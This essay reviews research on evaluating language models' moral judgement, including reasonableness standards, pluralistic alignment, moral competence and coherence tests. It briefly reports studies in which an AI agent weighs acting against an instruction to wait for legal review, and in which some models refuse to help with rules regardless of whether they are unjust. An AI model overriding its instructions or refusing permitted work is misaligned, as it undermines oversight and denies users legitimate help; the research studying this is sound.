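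Snoswell and colleagues make the case for a different standard. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reasonable people can disagree about many moral problems, and about most of those above a certain level of complexity.
2. To get one correct answer from people who disagree, a researcher has to combine their judgements.
3. Different ways of combining them give different answers, with no way to choose between them, and the results may be inconsistent or plainly unreasonable.
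4. So, outside extreme cases, researchers have no true answer to score a model against.
5. In a society with many moral views, people don't require others to hold particular ones. They expect others to be reasonable, and they should expect the same of a model.

The last step follows Rawls, who argued in 1993 that people who cannot establish the moral truth should aim to cooperate. Snoswell and colleagues list four features of a reasonable agent: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. Other people can predict how such an agent will respond to a reason and take precautions against its errors.

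By this standard, a model may side with the sister or with her brother. But it has to give a proper reason, and it should apply the same considerations to a brother who refuses to pay for his sister. If it makes a mistake, it should be one people can understand, such as taking a vague remark for a promise.

The third step is the weakest. On a single yes-or-no question, the ordinary ways of combining equal votes all pick the majority's answer, and inconsistencies arise only across linked questions. A majority can also be evidence of the truth, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Researchers can't tell which case applies to their annotators without an independent way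 to know the right answers. The fourth step therefore still holds, but mainly because researchers can't check the annotators' accuracy, and less because there are many ways to count their votes.

### What the 69 papers test

The survey by Snoswell and colleagues shows how far current practice is from this standard. All but one of the 69 papers it covers evaluate verdicts, and 52 (75%) compare them with a reference answer. Only 28 (41%) test whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 27 (39%) assess the quality of the reasons. None investigates whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict. Three test whether a model detects that it needs more information.

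Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers (15%) in their survey that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but they later write that the first mark of a reasonable agent, that its verdicts are reasonable, "is still untouched". They may mean that nobody has worked out a defensible range and that the ten papers rely on rough limits, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

In a simple version of this test, a verdict counts as acceptable if at least 20% of people give it. Suppose a benchmark has 60 items on which 95% of people agree and 40 on which they split 60 to 40. Model A's verdict differs from the majority's on 30 of the divided items, and Model B's differs on five of the clear ones.

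| | Majority agreement | Verdicts in the acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 100% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% |

The new score reverses the ranking, which seems right if both verdicts on the divided items are reasonable. But a model can't fail on those items, so only the 60 clear ones can distinguish between models, and on those the new score is the same as majority agreement. ETHICS, which left out divisive cases, therefore already comes close to testing the first mark. On contested questions, evaluators have to tell good models from bad ones by their reasons, their consistency and the kinds of mistakes they make.

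Those marks also depend on moral judgement. A researcher testing consistency must decide which cases are morally similar, and some people will think an eldest daughter's case differs from a youngest son's because she owes more. Calling something a mistake, even a reasonable one, requires some idea of the right answer. Snoswell and colleagues can point to errors of fact or to the extreme cases where they accept there is a moral truth, but the fourth mark then covers far fewer cases.

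### Who draws the bounds

Someone has to decide which verdicts are reasonable. A researcher could poll people and set a minimum level of support, as in the example, but small polls often misjudge whether a view meets it. With ten annotators and a 20% threshold, a view that 15% of the population holds passes 46% of the time, and a view that 25% holds fails 24% of the time. A larger poll solves that problem, but not the more basic one that a popular view can be unreasonable.

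Experts could set the bounds of what counts as reasonable instead, though they disagree too. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed on most verdicts but split on cases such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb, where, according to the paper, trained human raters usually diverge as well. But the test only requires experts to agree on which positions are reasonable, and two philosophers who disagree about torture may still agree that both of their positions are. The harder cases are those where one side considers the other's view unreasonable.

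In practice, the companies that train the models set many of the bounds on acceptable disagreement. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views and disagreements into a principle, label or score that a company can train on. Anthropic's own judgements often enter at this early stage, through its choice of principles, prompts and thresholds. These choices also determine which disagreements count as open-minded and which count as misalignment.

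Data about people's judgements may be the only check on whoever decides which moral views are reasonable. Suppose a panel of philosophers rules it unreasonable to think that the sister owes her brother anything. If a survey found that 36% of people think she does, and can explain why, the panel would have a reason to reconsider. Without the survey, the panel might never learn that it had mistaken its own views for the only reasonable ones. But survey results alone can't settle the question, because popular views can also be wrong. A poll of Aristotle's fellow citizens would probably have supported his defence of slavery.

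In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, a co-author of the survey, now calls a response reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a range that is "socially acceptable". What is socially acceptable depends on the people in a society, so a researcher has to ask them. This standard gives human judgements a role again, limiting the answers a model may give without determining a single one.

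### Three ways to respect disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want from a model when people disagree.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request, such as that of a religion, an ethical theory or a group of people. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

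| Goal | What the sister would read | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range | Both views, with the main reasons for each | Which reasonable answers the reply covers |
| Follow a given view | The verdict of the tradition she names | How faithfully the reply reflects that tradition |
| Mirror the population | "Acceptable" in 64% of runs and "unacceptable" in 36% | Distance between the human and model shares |

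For the first goal, Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of reasonable answers that the reply includes, and *precision* is the share of the included answers that are reasonable. Suppose there are four reasonable answers: the sister owes nothing, she owes what she promised, she should offer a loan, or she should pay. A reply that covers three of these and adds that younger brothers never deserve help scores 3/4 on both measures. Majority agreement can't score this reply because the reply doesn't settle on one verdict.

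A badly drawn window leads to false balance, where a reply treats a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were poor at expressing certainty. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to cover several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. This makes the first goal easier to reach, but someone still has to choose the perspectives.

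Steerable pluralism requires checking whether a model's answers are faithful to the perspective it was steered towards. Human raters can do this, as can a model trained to recognise that perspective. A case may have only one faithful verdict under an ethical theory, but several for a population whose members disagree. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, which steers a model towards an individual user's values. With personalisation, a developer must decide which values a user may choose, and describing a group too broadly brings back the problem of stereotypes.

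A correct verdict is also weak evidence that a model has adopted the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models with the decision policies of organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the policy. If the sister asks for a Kantian answer, a model could reach the right verdict by weighing consequences, then get the next case wrong because the two approaches lead to different verdicts there.

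The three goals conflict. If a model always presents the full range, it gives the same answer in every run, so it can't mirror a population in which most people firmly hold one view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state both the goal and the people it refers to: the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The paper identifies one such combination, presenting the range of reasonable answers *within* a group, as an opportunity. A Catholic who asks what Catholics think about a moral question might learn more from that range than from a single supposedly Catholic verdict.

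### A prejudice held by 30% of people

A model that mirrors a population also reproduces its prejudices. If 30% of people in a country think that a landlord may turn away tenants because of their religion, a distributionally pluralistic model would say so in 30% of its answers to that question.

For some purposes, a model should reproduce human prejudice. Suppose a charity uses a model to predict how people will answer a survey about housing. If the model never expressed prejudice, the charity would underestimate how common it is and how much discrimination tenants face. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for this kind of use, including simulating populations and piloting surveys.

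Advice is different. If a million landlords asked the model whether they could turn away such tenants, it would tell about 300,000 that they could. Which landlords got that answer would depend on chance, not their situation, and this is a problem even when both views are reasonable. The sister gains nothing from a verdict the model picks at random, even with the right odds. A single reply that gives the proportions would better serve a user who wants to know what people think.

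A model that leaves the prejudice out would still score worse on the distance measures. If it never expresses the view that 30% of people hold, its total variation distance from the population is at least 0.30, however well it matches everyone else. A researcher can avoid this by removing the prejudiced answers from the human data and rescaling the rest. If 50% of people think landlords must accept such tenants and 20% would allow exceptions in shared homes, the new target is about 71% and 29%. But deciding which answers to remove is a moral judgement, so the score no longer just compares the model with people.

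Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones. But they count an answer as reasonable if either there is suggestive evidence for it or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and 30% is surely a significant swath. Only the further restrictions they allow developers to impose, such as safety rules, would keep the prejudice out.

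Majority agreement gives the right result here only because the prejudice happens to be a minority view, with 30% support. If support rose to 51%, a model would have to express the prejudice every time to get a perfect score, whereas a model that mirrored the population would still contradict it in 49% of its answers.

A minority's size therefore doesn't show how much weight its view deserves. Suppose that 30% of people think it wrong to eat meat, and 30% share the landlord's view. Opponents of meat appeal to the suffering of animals, which most meat-eaters also consider bad, even if they give it less weight. The landlord denies tenants a consideration that he would expect for himself, and his view often rests on false beliefs about them. A model that advises on food should probably mention the objection to meat, and would still have good reason to do so if only 2% of people held it. A model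 that advises landlords can report that the prejudice is common without treating it as a reasonable option.

Not everyone will accept where this draws the line. Some landlords would say that they, too, are defending something others value, such as the right to choose their neighbours. That dispute is about reasons, so measuring the shares more precisely won't settle it.

### Performance and competence

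A model might also give acceptable answers for bad reasons, or for no moral reasons at all. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published an article in *Nature* on how to test for this. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish *moral performance*, giving appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, giving them based on morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, accepts that many people prefer AI advice to human advice, but says that calling this moral expertise presumes a capacity nobody has tests for.

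The distinction matters most on cases that nobody has checked. If a model allocates organs well in a thousand test cases because it copies familiar patterns, it may fail on a new case that doesn't fit them. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale. They describe three obstacles to testing for it.

Haas and colleagues call the first problem, imitation, the *facsimile problem*. Models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be memorised. Haas and colleagues propose new cases in which the familiar response is wrong. A pair of cases in *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, shows how this could work. An infertile man and his wife want a child, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and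 keeping it from his son. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. In both, the husband becomes the child's half-brother as well as its father, which may prompt a model to draw on what people have written about incest. A competent model should recognise that the second version lacks the deception and the sex that make the first one wrong.

Haas and colleagues also warn that models are brittle, and cite an example where models gave opposite answers to the same questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to test each case with several wordings and formats.

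The second obstacle is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues recommend using cases whose details can be changed, some morally relevant and some not. If the model condemns the lie in 90% of runs, adding the party should lower that figure sharply, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should leave it unchanged. If the figure shifts equally in both cases, the model is responding to changes in the text without distinguishing the morally relevant ones.

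The third difficulty is pluralism, meaning that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues do not think a better test can remove it, and they suggest a global effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. In their slides, Moore and Gottlieb quote a student who asks how anyone would define a culturally acceptable range of responses, and what to do when people disagree about it. A Spanish or Egyptian panel would face the same dispute as a worldwide one, though among fewer people.

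Some evidence suggests that imitation is a real problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assesses 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It reports that models of every size mostly used the language of the two highest stages, whatever the dilemma or prompt, whereas most people do not. This alone proves little, because a person who reasoned well could also use such language all the time. Stronger evidence is that some of the models chose actions that did not fit their stated justifications. The paper proposes testing this directly, with dilemmas where the high-minded answer conflicts with the logically correct action.

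A test of reasoning can end up testing memory. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) take arguments from a philosophy encyclopedia and ask models to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion, rather than scoring their verdicts. One argument has the premise that it is not irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees lifelong pleasure but cuts you off from reality, and concludes that pleasure is not the only thing of value.

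Twelve models got F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. Much of the difficulty came from the format. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. When models had to supply the conclusion, removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered their scores and often raised them, so they had probably learned these famous arguments in training. Nobody had to decide who was right about pleasure, but a single annotator built the set of reference arguments.

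People might not pass these tests either. We can't directly observe another person's moral reasons, and people also change their answers when the wording changes. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give one reason to require more evidence from models. Fluent language normally comes from someone who understands it, so readers sense a mind behind it even when the evidence for one is weak. We can rely on shared biology and upbringing when we judge what other people understand, but for a model the evidence has to come from tests of each capacity separately.

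### Coherence without a human baseline

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to test competence without asking whose morality is right. In their proposal, from September 2026, they reason that a system can't follow any set of values unless its decisions form a coherent policy. They set four conditions for one:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant should not change the verdict.
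- *Monotonicity*: as one relevant quantity increases, such as the harm at stake, the rate of a given choice may stay level or move in one direction, but should not swing back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: repeated runs should mostly give the same verdict.
- *Pareto viability*: the model should not choose an option when everyone affected prefers the other and every relevant authority permits it.

In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it should act at once. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings and at five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In other versions, everyone involved favours the same option, which tests the fourth condition. The other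 scenarios involve selling a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about data policy. The researchers tested nine leading models, with 10,500 runs for each.

To measure stability, Libert and colleagues take the variance of the choice rates across wordings and subtract the part that chance would produce:

σ² = max(0, s² − p̄(1 − p̄) / n).

Here s² is the variance across the five wordings, p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of runs per wording. Suppose a model is run 100 times per wording and intervenes in 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10% of runs for the five wordings. Then p̄ is 0.5, s² is 0.16 and the part due to chance is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. Subtracting this from s² leaves a variance of 0.1575, which is a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. If the rate were close to 50% for every wording, the model would be stable but not decisive.

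No model was coherent across all three scenarios, and doing well on one did not predict doing well on another. At the same level of harm, changing only the wording shifted how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points. A benchmark with one wording per item could therefore give such a model full marks or none, and neither score would reveal much about how it behaves in use.

Libert and colleagues conclude that the concept of alignment can't yet be meaningfully applied to agents based on language models. Three scenarios are a narrow basis for that claim, especially since each forces a choice between acting and holding back under time pressure. They didn't give the scenarios to people, so we don't know how inconsistent human answers would be, though few people would go from almost never intervening to almost always intervening because of a paraphrase.

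The tests also rely on human judgement, even without a baseline. Libert and colleagues describe the fourth condition as their only normative commitment, but somebody has to decide whether two wordings are morally equivalent, and even a one-letter change can matter. The method's real advantage is that these decisions are usually much less controversial than a verdict on the sister.

A model could meet these conditions without being good. A model that always refused tenants of a certain religion would be stable and decisive, and its constant refusal rate would satisfy monotonicity. The fourth condition would not rule it out either, because landlord and tenant want different things. Libert and colleagues accept this, and call their conditions a floor for alignment rather than a target.

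Decisiveness is more open to dispute. A model that mirrors an evenly split population gets the worst possible score for decisiveness, so a developer can't fully satisfy both decisiveness and distributional pluralism on the same question. A model that deliberately gave two equally deserving kidney patients an equal chance would also look undecided, although its policy would be principled. A model that consistently waits for a human to decide, however, does count as decisive.

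Lazar reports a related test of whether models' preferences are consistent. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each statement containing more of some good or bad feature than the one before. They compared every statement with 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. If a model prefers each step of a ladder to the previous one, it should also choose each step more often over the same unrelated statement. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%. Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that violated the expected order, but the figures make sense only as the share that followed it.

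Sampling could account for some of the failures. If two neighbouring steps would win 50% and 60% of their comparisons in the long run, and each gets only 20 comparisons, the better step will still record fewer wins about one time in five. Even a fully coherent model would therefore sometimes appear to break the order, and the published summary doesn't report how many failures to expect from chance alone.

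### Why those who disagree should accept the answer

A person on the losing side of a moral dispute may ask why a model's verdict should count for anything. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raised this problem in a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, which examined three ways of giving a model its values: collecting judgements from a crowd (as with Delphi), training on people's ratings of replies, and training the model to follow written principles (*constitutional* methods). They argued that all three fail to accommodate reasonable disagreement, because they give people who disagree neither good reason to believe a controversial verdict nor good political reason to accept it.

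A model may disagree with someone who thinks the sister should pay. If the model learned from a crowd, this person knows only that more annotators took the other side. Training on ratings adds a preference for replies that raters liked, which may have nothing to do with whether those replies were right. If the model was trained to follow a constitution, the person can at least read the principles, but an unelected company wrote them.

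The best reply treats the two kinds of grounds separately. On belief, Lazar argues that constitutional training has produced models that reason well about cases their developers never foresaw. His group asked models to help users get round rules, some of which deserved to be obeyed while others were unjust or absurd. GPT models refused at nearly the same rate in both cases and Grok seldom refused in either, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Claude's result fits his argument, but Gemini's weakens it, because he describes its training, as far as outsiders can tell, as less focused on this kind of reasoning. People who disagree with a judgement can also examine and answer good reasoning for it, which they can't do with a vote count.

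The political reply is that people can accept a decision they think is wrong if the procedure was fair, as they do after losing an election. Libert and colleagues list several such proposals, including fair processes for choosing a model's principles and norms that the people in a given setting could agree to. They also warn that democratic methods face their own impossibility results, such as List and Pettit's. These results show that no procedure can meet every condition at once, but they don't show that all procedures are equally unfair, and countries hold elections despite them.

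How strong this reply needs to be depends on what the model does. A model that gives advice can set out the reasonable views and leave the decision to the person it advises, so nobody has to accept a verdict they reject. A system that allocates kidneys has to choose one patient over another, and the other patient's family can reasonably ask who approved the rule it used.
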